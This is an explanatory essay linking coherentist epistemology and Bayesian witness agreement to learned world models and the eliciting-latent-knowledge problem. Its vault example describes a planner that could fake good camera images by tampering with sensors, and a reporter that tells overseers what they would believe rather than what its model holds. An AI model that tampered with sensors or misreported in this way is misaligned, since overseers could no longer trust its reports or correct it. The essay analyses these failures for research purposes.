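# Can a self-consistent learned world model drift away from the world its overseers care about?

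## What is a world model, and where can it come apart from the world?

A world model is the part of a learned system that represents how its environment works and predicts what its sensors will record next. Engineers build world models into robots and game-playing programs so that the machine can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. Researchers also look for them inside large language models, which learn to predict text and which nobody designed to contain a world model. A system's overseers are the people or mechanisms that judge its behaviour and give it feedback. They usually check a world model by how well its predictions fit the incoming data and one another. Philosophers have long argued over a similar check on beliefs, and a long-standing objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have no connection with reality. Whether this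 objection applies to learned models depends on what goes into their training and on which of several gaps between model and world is at issue.

### Training by prediction error

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the setting in terms borrowed from control engineering. At each moment the world is in some state: where every object is, which wires carry current, who is in the building. Sensors turn part of that state into an observation. The system acts, the state changes, and a new observation arrives. The system never receives the state itself, only the history of its observations and actions. From that history and a proposed action, the model computes a probability for every observation that might come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make

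log P_model(next observation | history, action)

as large as possible, summed over the recorded examples. With the sign flipped, this is the prediction error. A model that gave probability 0.99 to the picture that then arrived has an error of about 0.01. A model that gave the same picture probability 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. No person has to label anything, since the next observation is itself the answer, and developers can therefore train on enormous collections of video.

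The target of this training is the true probability of the next observation. If s is the present state and s′ the next one, and if we leave out uncertainty about which environment the system is in, Zhu's expression for it comes to

P(next observation | history, action) = Σ P(next observation | s′) · P(s′ | s, action) · P(s | history),

where the sum runs over all the possible values of s and s′. The states do their work in the middle of the formula and then drop out. Two worlds that differ in their hidden states, but produce the same observations with the same probabilities, set the model exactly the same target.

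A latent variable is a fact that influences the observations but is not one of them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stress that a variable is latent *for* somebody. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It stopped being latent for Johann Galle in 1846, when he found it with a telescope about one degree from its calculated position. Two parties with the same data may also differ in how well they can infer a latent variable. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive the raw output of a laser scanner, which the operator cannot interpret. The shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both, but the drone may estimate them far more accurately.

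### Consistency, coherence and fit

People praise a model or a set of beliefs for "hanging together" when they may mean any of three things.

Consistency is the absence of contradiction, and it is easy to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent, but none of them gives any reason to believe the others.

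Claims are coherent when they support one another. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these claims entails another, and John may still be innocent, but each claim is more probable if the other two are true. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined the relation this way.

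Fit with observations depends on something outside the set. A weather model's prediction of 10°C fits if the thermometer reads 10°C. A model can fit observations without much coherence, as a table of past temperatures does when it matches every reading it contains but no entry explains any other. A model can also be coherent without fitting observations, and Zhu gives an extreme example from machine learning. Many systems predict their own compressed summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. If the part that makes the summaries learns to output the same constant whatever happens, a system that predicts that constant is always right but has learned nothing about the observations. Designers have to add something to the training to prevent this collapse, such as a requirement to reconstruct the observations or a penalty on summaries that are all alike.

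Less extreme versions occur in working systems. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, warns that a generated video of the future can look entirely plausible without capturing what the robot's actions do. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The models often chose settings that worked but gave coherent explanations that named the wrong mechanism. These explanations lacked grounding, which is the dependence of beliefs or reports on the facts they are about, beyond their fit with one another. A reader can judge an explanation's coherence from the text alone, but has to look at the compiler to judge its grounding.

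### A diamond, a camera and a planner

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives a simple example. A diamond sits in a vault, in a building with many actuators that can stop a thief. The combinations needed are too complicated for the owners to operate, so they hand control to an AI system. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the stream of camera images and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. The owners, who are the overseers here, judge which predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

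The design is powerful because nobody needs to understand the plan. That also creates a problem, because the search is for plans that lead to a good *picture*. A plan can produce one by keeping the diamond on its pedestal, or by letting the diamond be taken and either leaving a convincing fake in its place or doctoring the camera feed. Making the measurements show a good outcome without bringing it about is called sensor tampering.

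### Four ways to come apart

"The model has lost touch with the world" could describe four different situations in this vault, only one of which raises the prediction error on the camera images.

**Misprediction.** The predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, but when the system carries out the plan, the camera shows an empty pedestal. The model mispredicted its own readings, so its prediction error jumps. Zhu notes that learned models are least dependable on sequences of events unlike those in their training data, and a planner that searches widely is likely to reach such sequences. The error appears only once the readings come in, when the diamond may already be gone. A common precaution is to execute only the first step of a plan, look at the new observation and plan again.

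**False readings.** Now the thief has hung a photograph of the diamond on a screen in front of the lens. The predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond and the camera records one, so the prediction error is close to zero. A predictor that forecast the true contents of the room would do much worse. If it gave the diamond picture a probability of 0.01, it would receive the penalty of 4.6 worked out above. Training on prediction error therefore pushes a model towards forecasting the false reading.

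Tampering can make the prediction error smaller than it was when the camera worked. Even a perfect predictor of a working camera's images has some error, because shadows and passing guards are partly random. A still photograph has no randomness, so the error can fall to zero. Chacón Sartori's "observability gap" measures what the overseers lose. It is one minus the share of the uncertainty about the underlying causes that the observations remove. If the diamond is as likely to be there as not, a reliable camera removes all the uncertainty and the gap is 0, while a camera that shows the same photograph either way removes none and the gap is 1.

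A sensor can give false readings because of a simple fault, without tampering by a person or an AI. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always reports "no wind". In their example, the system learned about wind while the gauge worked and then learns of the fault, so it can ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other instruments. If we change the example so that the gauge jams before training begins and nothing else in the data depends on the wind, the model could come to represent a place where the air never moves. It would then be wrong about the wind without any increase in its prediction error.

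**Misreporting.** Christiano and colleagues think that in the tampering case the predictor in some sense "knows" about the screen. It correctly predicted the result of a long, complicated series of actions, including what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could do that without representing the tampering somewhere. To get at this information, they imagine a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

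Suppose the reporter answers yes while the predictor represents the diamond as stolen. The overseers are badly misinformed, but the world model has not drifted. If they keep the predictor's parameters fixed while training the reporter, the forecasts and the prediction error stay the same. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model. The reporter's yes is neither. An honest reporter attached to the model of the windless place would say "no wind" on a stormy day because the model is wrong. The two false answers look alike from outside but need different repairs. Overseers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which answers from what the model represents as true, but they risk getting an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would believe.

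The predictor may have no category that corresponds to "the diamond", a problem called **ontology mismatch**. Christiano and colleagues start with a mild case, a model that tracks what is at each point in space. Translation is then easy in principle, because one can search the points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. They worry more about models whose internal workings match no human concept, at either a higher or a lower level. Prediction error depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so two models with the same outputs have the same error, however differently they represent what produces the readings.

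Experiments suggest that a model can predict accurately without using the categories people expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits and then tested how it extrapolated from small amounts of new information, on the theory that extrapolation reveals a model's assumptions about the world. The model predicted trajectories very well but showed no leaning towards Newtonian mechanics, and the force law the researchers recovered from its predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, reports that this happened even with a model the size of GPT-2, an early large language model, and a training set of 20 billion tokens (units of data). The finding covers one small domain and one theory chosen in advance, so the model may have had some other workable scheme of its own. That would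 still be a mismatch with the categories people use. A model that represented the vault as atoms might describe it more accurately than its owners could and still have no ready answer to the question they care about.

### Coherentism, foundationalism and the data

The philosophical dispute is about what justifies a belief. A person who expects the rubbish collection tomorrow because tomorrow is Tuesday needs a reason to think that tomorrow is Tuesday, and then a reason for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes foundationalism as the view that these chains end in basic beliefs, which are justified without depending on other beliefs for their justification. The belief that one has a headache is a typical candidate. All other justified beliefs ultimately depend on basic ones. Coherentism denies that there are basic beliefs.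 In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces to Laurence BonJour, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs because the system is coherent, and a single belief is justified by cohering with the rest.

This is a theory of justification, and most of its modern defenders distinguish it from the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes that second theory, on which a proposition is true because it coheres with a "specified set" of propositions, which might be everything that people actually believe. Its main rival, the correspondence theory, makes truth depend on objective features of the world. Someone can use coherence to decide what to believe without holding that truth consists in coherence. Even if nobody could compare their beliefs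 directly with the facts, there could still be facts that make those beliefs true or false. Suppose the vault's camera, door log and guard's statement all support one another, but the diamond is gone. A coherentist about justification can say that the owners' belief that the diamond is safe is justified but false. A coherence theorist about truth, if the specified set is what everyone concerned believes, seems committed to saying that the diamond is there. The question of whether a self-consistent model can drift away from the world therefore makes sense only if truth is more than coherence.

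A predictive model's data come from outside it, so it is not a pure coherentist system. A forecast that disagrees with the next camera image counts as an error even if it agrees with all the model's other forecasts. In this respect the model resembles the theories that coherentists have actually defended, most of which give a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour's "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise in us without inference or choice, are one example. Critics often classify these theories as a weak foundationalism.

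However, outside data enter only through the readings, so they constrain beliefs about the diamond only as far as the readings depend on it. The data also don't arrive all the time. Zhu describes systems that learn how to act from simulated experience, in which the model generates each step from its own previous one and a learned predictor may also supply the reward. During such a run, the model receives no camera images that could show its predictions to be wrong.

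## Why might a coherent set of beliefs have nothing to do with the world?

While a model trains on experience it generated, it can check a prediction only against other predictions. Critics of coherentism think that anyone who relies on coherence alone is always in this position. Their argument took its modern form in the 1930s, when Moritz Schlick and Otto Neurath, both members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, disagreed about the foundation of scientific knowledge. Neurath held that people can compare a statement only with other statements. He counted observation reports as statements too, and thought scientists could discard one that conflicted with too much of what they already accepted.

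Schlick argued in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that if coherence were enough for truth, a fairy tale would be as true as a history book, provided its author avoided contradictions. He also pointed out that a contradictory set of statements can be made consistent in more than one way, depending on which statements we drop, and consistency alone doesn't determine which ones to drop. He thought coherence had seemed good enough only because its defenders took their examples from science, whose statements already come from observation.

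Schlick wanted to check his guidebook's count of a cathedral's spires by looking at the cathedral. *Hidden Agendas Knowledge and Verification* recounts that his colleagues found a "detestable metaphysics" in this comparison of a statement with a thing. One weakness of his account was that the momentary observations he treated as foundations lost their authority and became ordinary hypotheses as soon as anyone used them to accept or reject a claim.

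Carl Hempel, who took Neurath's side, answered the fairy-tale argument in 1935 by saying that the system we call true is the one the scientists of our own culture have adopted. This picks out one system, but it relies on a fact about scientists' behaviour rather than on coherence among statements. Most later replies have the same difficulty, because they work only as far as they bring in a fact from outside the system.

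### The two objections

Schlick was attacking a theory of truth, but his points apply just as well to coherence as a theory of justification. The isolation objection runs as follows:

1. If coherence alone justifies beliefs, then only the relations among the beliefs matter.
2. Those relations could be exactly as they are if the world outside had no influence on the beliefs.
3. In that case, it would be a coincidence if the beliefs were true.
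4. So coherence alone gives no good reason to think that beliefs about the world are true.

A coherentist can complain that this proves too much. A person's visual experiences could also be exactly as they are if a demon were producing them, and few critics conclude that seeing a table is no reason to believe in it. To get from "could" to "no good reason", the critic needs some ground for thinking that isolated coherent systems are easy to come by. The alternative systems objection provides one:

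1. For every coherent system of beliefs, there are many others that are equally coherent but contradict it.
2. If coherence were enough for justification, the beliefs in all of these systems would be justified.
3. Systems that contradict one another can't all be true, so most of them must contain falsehoods.
4. So coherence is not a good sign of truth.

Two coherent stories could explain what the camera in the vault shows. In one, the guard stayed at his post, nobody opened the door, and the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. In the other, the thief bribed the guard, an accomplice edited the door log, and the camera shows a photograph of the diamond. In each story, the parts help to explain one another. The first story may be more probable because few guards take bribes, but we know that from experience of guards, not from the story's coherence.

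Training on data partly answers the isolation objection, because the readings influence the learned model. But it does not answer the alternative systems objection when the rival systems predict the same readings, as these two stories do.

### BonJour's attempt to let the world in

Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) contains the most detailed attempt to meet both objections. BonJour judged coherence by five criteria, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent. It is more coherent if it is also probabilistically consistent, and someone who believes both that it will rain and that rain is extremely improbable fails this test. Coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections among the beliefs. It falls if the system splits into largely unconnected parts, or if it contains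 anomalies that nothing in it explains.

BonJour said little about how to weigh the criteria against one another. Counting connections also favours large systems because they have more room for connections, though one could divide by the number of beliefs. Even consistency is hard to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation that checking the truth table for 138 beliefs would take more than twenty billion years, even if each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. A truth table is the crudest method, and coherentism requires only that the beliefs be consistent, not that anyone verify it. But an overseer who wants to certify a large model as consistent will have to rely on checking samples.

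All five criteria concern relations among beliefs, so a patient novelist could satisfy them. This is where BonJour's cognitively spontaneous beliefs, the ones that arise without inference or choice, come in. Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, sets out how they were supposed to work. A woman looks at her desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. She can justify this belief by an argument:

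1. The belief arose spontaneously and is of the visual kind.
2. The light is normal, and she has taken no hallucinogenic drugs.
3. Spontaneous visual beliefs that arise in such conditions are likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Every premise here is another belief, which needs support from the rest of her system. Experience causes the belief about the book but never justifies it directly, so the theory remains coherentist. But the new belief can still conflict with her expectations, and if she expected a blue book, she has to revise something in her system. Someone who tried to live by a fairy tale would presumably run into such conflicts constantly.

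BonJour then required this kind of input. Under his Observation Requirement, a system is a candidate for justification only if it contains laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. A believer therefore cannot protect a favourite system by dismissing everything she sees.

### Counterfeit observations

Haack found that the requirement has two possible meanings. It may require only that the woman *believe* that she has reliable spontaneous beliefs. A coherentist can accept this because it is a condition on her beliefs alone, but a novelist can give a character the same beliefs. Or it may require that she *really have* beliefs that come from her senses. That would guarantee some input, but then justification would no longer depend only on relations among beliefs, so the theory would not be coherentist. Haack showed that BonJour had moved from one meaning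 to the other. When he introduced the requirement, he wrote that it guarantees "at least apparent" input from the world. Some thirty pages later, where his argument depends on real input, he dropped that qualification.

The counterfeit-input objection is that any of the rival coherent systems can include beliefs that certain observations occurred and that observations of that kind have been reliable. From inside the system, a planted observation looks like a genuine one. Haack's 1992 paper contains the core of the objection, and BonJour accepted it in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), crediting her criticism along with that of many others. He wrote that a coherentist theory can contain a semblance of input but cannot guarantee that it is more than that.

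In 1985 BonJour had tried to block the objection by requiring that someone actually believe the system and use it. He thought an arbitrary system would soon become incoherent in use. In 1997 he explained why this fails. To notice that her system is becoming incoherent, the believer has to be directly aware of which beliefs she actually has. A coherentist can allow her only further beliefs about her beliefs, and the rival systems can contain those too. BonJour gave up what he called "thoroughgoing coherentism", though he still thought the right theory would have a large coherentist component.

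The defence that BonJour withdrew works better for a learned model than it did for a person. Engineers don't depend on the model's awareness of itself, because they can run it, record its forecasts and compare them with what the camera then shows. They can also insist on the stronger meaning of the Observation Requirement, since they don't have to be coherentists. If a training set mixes camera images with images the model generated, they can record which is which.

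Even the stronger meaning allows outside input that comes from the wrong thing. A photograph on a screen in front of a person's eyes causes real visual experiences and real spontaneous beliefs. Haack's distinction between real and merely supposed observations doesn't exclude sensor tampering, because tampering produces real observations of a photograph. To rule that out, somebody would have to check what caused the reading.

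### Does long-run stability show contact with reality?

BonJour also argued that if a system stays coherent and stable over a long period while observations keep coming in, the best explanation is that its beliefs correspond, at least roughly, to an independent reality. He thought the case grows stronger as the period grows longer. The reasoning resembles C. I. Lewis's example of independent witnesses, in which we infer from their agreement that what they report is true.

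A forecasting theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician A. Philip Dawid, shows that a believer's own confidence in such stability is weak evidence for it. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. Her probabilities are coherent in the narrower Bayesian sense of obeying the axioms of probability. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and likewise for her other forecasts.

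Let xᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be her probability of rain given everything that happened before. Choose an endless series of days by any rule that uses only information available before each forecast. Dawid proved that, over the first n chosen days,

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) → 0

with probability 1. The proof treats each difference xᵢ − pᵢ as the winnings from a bet. Since pᵢ is her own probability, each bet is fair by her lights, and the average winnings from a long series of fair bets with bounded stakes tend to zero.

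The forecaster herself assigns the probability of 1 to being calibrated. Suppose she is sure that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. She says 50% every time and is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at one half. In fact the coin has two heads. After a thousand heads in a row she still says 50%, and she has not contradicted herself, because her view gives that run the same tiny probability as any other particular run of a thousand tosses. She was certain of being calibrated before the first toss, so her certainty can't be evidence that her forecasts match the coin's behavior. Dawid himself thought the theorem counted against the idea that obeying the axioms is enough.

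The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) that such failures are typical. For any forecaster, some possible weather defeats her: it stays dry whenever she puts the chance of rain above one half, and it rains whenever she doesn't. At least one of these two kinds of day must come up endlessly often, and on those days her average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least one half. This weather can begin after any finite record, however good. Belot proved that a given forecaster fails to be calibrated on all but a small set of sequences, in a topological sense of "small".

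But a topologically small set can have high probability. The sequences of coin tosses in which the proportion of heads converges to one half also form a small set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. So Belot's result does not show that miscalibration is likely, only that the forecaster's certainty comes from her own probabilities and that no finite record can justify it.

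BonJour's argument needs an actual record of success. If a model's forecasts of camera images have matched the images for a year, it is unlikely that someone made the model up at random. But the explanation BonJour thought best has a rival, which is that the model has learned only what the camera will show. A model that forecast the photograph on the vault's screen would have an excellent record too. For a learned model, the argument from stability therefore supports only conclusions about readings, and conclusions about the diamond need separate support.

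### Davidson: are beliefs mostly true by nature?

Donald Davidson agreed with the coherentists that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, he answered the isolation objection by denying that a whole system of beliefs could be cut off from the world. Suppose an interpreter is trying to work out what a stranger believes. If the stranger says a certain word whenever it starts to rain, the interpreter will take the word to mean rain and conclude that the stranger believes it is raining. In the simplest cases, then, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Most such beliefs are therefore true, and there is some reason to accept a belief that coheres with a largely true system.

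Davidson's rule can make beliefs true by changing what they are about. Suppose a brain has spent its whole life in a tank, with a computer feeding it signals. Under the rule, its "rain" beliefs are about states of the computer, and most of them are true, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to learn about rain. If a surgeon instead moved the brain into the tank only last night, its words still have the meanings they acquired outside, so many of its present beliefs are false.

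Both cases have counterparts among learned models. If an internal state of the vault's predictor has only ever varied with pictures of a diamond, Davidson's rule suggests that it represents the pictures, perhaps with perfect accuracy. If the predictor learned while the camera showed the real vault, and the screen went up later, the same state might count as representing the diamond and now be wrong. The predictor's beliefs could be mostly true in either case, and that wouldn't limit how wrong it could be about one particular diamond. Davidson's reply helps explain what a model's states are about, but it doesn't reassure an overseer.

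### Thagard and Haack: giving observation some weight of its own

Paul Thagard turned coherence into a calculation that starts with a set of claims and the constraints between them. A hypothesis and an observation it explains should be accepted or rejected together, and only one of two contradictory claims should be accepted. The best view is the division into accepted and rejected claims that best satisfies these constraints. Thagard added a principle of data priority, which gives observation reports a degree of acceptability of their own.

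Suppose a camera shows a diamond. One hypothesis is that the lens has a clear view of the diamond, and the other is that it faces a screen. With weights chosen only for illustration, a set of beliefs earns one point for accepting an observation, one for keeping a hypothesis together with something it explains, and two for not accepting both hypotheses. Each hypothesis then scores four, so the two are equally coherent. If a guard then reports sticky tape on the lens housing, which only the screen hypothesis explains, that hypothesis rises to six points, while the other can score at most five.

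Without the points for observations, the result would still be a tie, because rejecting both the guard's report and the screen hypothesis would not lower the score. Data priority allows the tape to count, but it also allows a forgery to count. A false inspection report saying that the lens is clear would bring back the tie, and a second false report would produce the wrong result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Thagard's theory as a weak foundationalism because it gives some claims support that does not come from coherence. This is not a problem for a learned model, and Thagard's principle of data priority carries over easily. Ordinary training on prediction error gives observations even more priority than Thagard does. He lets a reasoner reject an observation that fits badly with everything else, but a model in training has to predict false readings as well as true ones.

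Susan Haack's theory, foundherentism, also combines the two traditions. She compares justification to solving a crossword. The clues correspond to experience and the crossing entries to a person's other beliefs, and a good answer fits both. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) makes the degree of justification depend on how strongly the evidence supports the belief, how secure the supporting beliefs are independently of it, and how comprehensive the evidence is.

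One of her examples is a man who looks at a day-old chick in good light and correctly believes that it is female. But a normal observer can't tell the sex of a day-old chick, so what he sees supports "that is a chick" much better than "that is a female chick". Similarly, the picture from the camera in the vault may strongly support the claim that something in front of the lens looks like a diamond, but give much weaker support to the claim that the diamond is there.

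BonJour complained that Haack never explained how a raw experience becomes available to the believer as evidence for a claim. A learned model avoids part of this difficulty because engineers specify exactly how the camera's numbers enter the training calculation, but what those numbers indicate about the room remains an open question. Haack also concedes that if an evil demon were deceiving us, our standards of justification would break down and nothing else could indicate the truth either. She considers the demon an idle hypothesis. Sensor tampering is a much less idle one, because tampering is a way for a planner to get the good pictures it searches for. But a tampered camera, unlike a demon, is a local fault, so overseers can follow Haack's demand for comprehensive evidence and look for clues that the tampering did not reach.

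### Can a model fill gaps by coherence?

Some people in AI expect more from coherence than the philosophers' replies suggest. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and that lies are disconnected from it. If so, a language model trained on incomplete and partly false text could use the connections among truths to fill in missing ones and remove errors. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines when this could work.

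He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x, in the middle row of the left-hand column. Suppose someone deletes "the x is not in the right-hand column" from a list of truths about the grid. We can still deduce it if the list still includes two others: the x is in neither the top row nor the bottom row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. The facts overlap so much that no single one is indispensable. Much of geography is like this, and a model trained on enough text about where cities lie could work out relations that appear in no text.

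The same connections can spread mistakes. Queloz cites a principle named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Suppose you know that the door is locked and that the guard is awake. From the first fact alone, you can infer "either the door is locked or the guard is asleep". If someone then persuades you that the door is unlocked, you can conclude from the inferred sentence that the guard is asleep. One false belief has overturned an unrelated true one, and it could have overturned any other true belief in the same way. A careful reasoner would avoid this by remembering that the inferred sentence rested only on the door being locked, and by dropping it along with that belief. That requires a record of which beliefs support which, and consistency alone doesn't provide one.

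Queloz thinks coherence can still help correct errors. When several witnesses collude, a detective may believe them at first. But a false story has consequences, and sooner or later one of them is likely to conflict with something the detective has established beyond doubt. When competing webs of statements are equally coherent, Queloz proposes using certified, authoritative sources as tie-breakers. This applies data priority to text. The trusted sources connect the web to the world, and because truths are connected to each other, these sources also bear on statements they never mention. How much the method can correct depends on how closely the facts in question are connected. The position of the x can be recovered from other facts about the grid, but a theft that left no trace anywhere else could not be inferred from other truths.

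Queloz doubts that the truths in ethics and politics form one web. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. For example, a person may believe they have reason to tell a friend a painful truth because honesty matters, and reason not to because kindness matters. Both of these beliefs may be right, whereas if two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong. The person may feel regret whichever belief they act on. If pluralism is true, a developer who filters a model's values for consistency would make the model's picture of human values less accurate.

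Utilitarians would reject the premise, since they think that a single value underlies all the others. A conflict of values can also be described without contradiction, as in "honesty counts for telling her, and kindness counts against", so a model could represent such conflicts. Queloz's stronger point is that knowing how someone weighed honesty against kindness in one case may reveal little about how they should weigh loyalty against fairness in another. A model would then have to learn more of these judgements one at a time.

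### Coherent explanations of the wrong cause

Queloz also distinguishes between producing a coherent answer and using coherence with other facts to find the answer. A model trained on good examples may learn to produce coherent answers without learning to use coherence to find them. Chacón Sartori's experiments, in which language models explained their attempts to tune compilers, give some idea of how accurate coherent answers are.

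In each round, a model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose one change and received the result. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check, and the runs took place in December 2025 and January 2026. In the compiler task, the model tried to speed up ten small numerical programs by choosing from twelve changes. It received only rough indicators of what the processor was doing, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fastest memory. In a second task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing from 24 changes. For this task it received direct measurements of the network's errors and the size of its learning steps.

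| Task | Measurements | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a compiler | Indirect | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | Direct | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model's theory didn't match the result. The model proposed processing several numbers at once to reduce failed memory look-ups. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of failed look-ups stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else, perhaps an effect that the indicators didn't cover. In the network task, the model once correctly diagnosed that its previous change had made training unstable, but its remedy failed, and the network's error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

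The 41% figure is approximate because a hypothesis "matched" whenever the relevant measurement moved as predicted, even if it did so by luck. Naming a true cause that the indicators couldn't register counted as a failure. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty from such effects at 10 to 15 percentage points. An appendix on how much history to show the model reports a mean success rate for compiler changes of 33% at best, which is hard to reconcile with the headline 72%. The two tasks also differ in ways other than the quality of their measurements. For instance, the models may have absorbed decades of programmers' written advice about compilers.

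Chacón Sartori describes the results as an inversion of the relation between coherence and grounding. But he assumed coherence was constant, rather than measuring it, because the models had to set out their reasoning in a fixed format. The gap between successful actions and accurate hypotheses does change sign between the tasks, but the experiments can't show whether a more coherent explanation is more or less likely to be right. He also takes the network task as a problem for foundationalism, since accurate observation did not lead to effective action. However, foundationalism is a theory about when beliefs are justified, and a doctor can be justified in a diagnosis without having a cure.

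A reader who accepted the compiler explanations because they made sense would often have accepted a cause that the measurements did not support. The explanations did much better in the task where the model could see the relevant quantities, but the comparison can't show that seeing them was the reason. Chacón Sartori suggests a cleaner test, keeping the network task the same while deliberately degrading the measurements.

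## When does agreement among sources make a claim more likely to be true?

Agreement among sources seems to turn weak evidence into strong evidence, and coherentists find their best examples in such cases. An owner who distrusts the camera in the vault might install two more and check whether all three agree, much as detectives and scientists compare their sources. In 1946, C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each alone proves little, but a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all chose the same one. Lewis compared it to drawing marbles from a very large collection that contains one white marble, and getting the white one every time.

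Lewis set two conditions for agreement among witnesses to make a claim more likely to be true. First, the witnesses must not have consulted one another. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) quotes a remark that without this condition, unreliable reporters would serve the truth whenever they "fudged their stories into agreement". Second, each report must have a little credibility of its own, apart from its agreement with the others. BonJour accepted the first condition but rejected the second. He thought that if the witnesses were truly independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they were all habitual liars. The second condition mattered to him because accepting it would have turned his theory into a weak foundationalism.

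### Why worthless reports stay worthless

We can settle the dispute by stating both conditions as probabilities. Let A be the claim that the diamond is in the vault, and ¬A the claim that it isn't. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second sources report A. We assume that A is neither certain nor impossible.

A source has zero individual credibility if its report alone leaves the probability of A where it was:

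P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

The sources are conditionally independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A).

This still allows us to predict one report from the other. If the first of two good cameras shows a diamond, the second probably will too, but only because the diamond is probably there.

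Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that two such sources achieve nothing by agreeing. The proof takes four steps:

1. Bayes' theorem says that P(A | E₁) = P(A) · P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁). If this equals P(A), then P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁).
2. P(E₁) is a weighted average of P(E₁ | A) and P(E₁ | ¬A). Since the first of these equals the average, the second must equal it too. So the source is just as likely to report A when A is false as when it is true. The same holds for E₂.
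3. By conditional independence, the probability of both reports is P(E₁ | A) · P(E₂ | A) if A is true and P(E₁ | ¬A) · P(E₂ | ¬A) if A is false. By step 2, these are equal.
4. The agreement is therefore no more probable if A is true than if it is false, and P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

The coincidence Lewis describes is real, but it is no more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If two witnesses each toss a coin to decide whether to report the diamond, both will report it one time in four, whether or not it is there. Olsson extended the result to sources that report different things, such as one witness who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal. The two claims support each other, but if neither report changes the probability of its own claim, the two reports together don't change the probability that both claims are true.

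The picture is different if each report has some credibility. For conditionally independent sources, the odds on A after the reports are

prior odds × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)].

When both ratios are above 1, the two reports together support A more strongly than either does alone. Agreement can multiply credibility that is already there, as Lewis thought, but if every ratio is 1, it doesn't make A any more likely.

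### What about habitual liars?

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche describes a case with ten equally likely suspects, in which twenty witnesses independently name the same one, Smith. If the witnesses have zero individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1. This seems hard to believe, because surely twenty people wouldn't pick the same name out of ten by chance.

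Agreement among witnesses can make a claim more likely to be true if each witness has some credibility, meaning that their report alone would raise the claim's probability. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects, including Smith, is guilty. Each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and liars pick one of the nine false names at random. If a witness is equally likely to be of either kind, a report that names Smith is nine times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so one report raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. A witness has zero credibility only when they are nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

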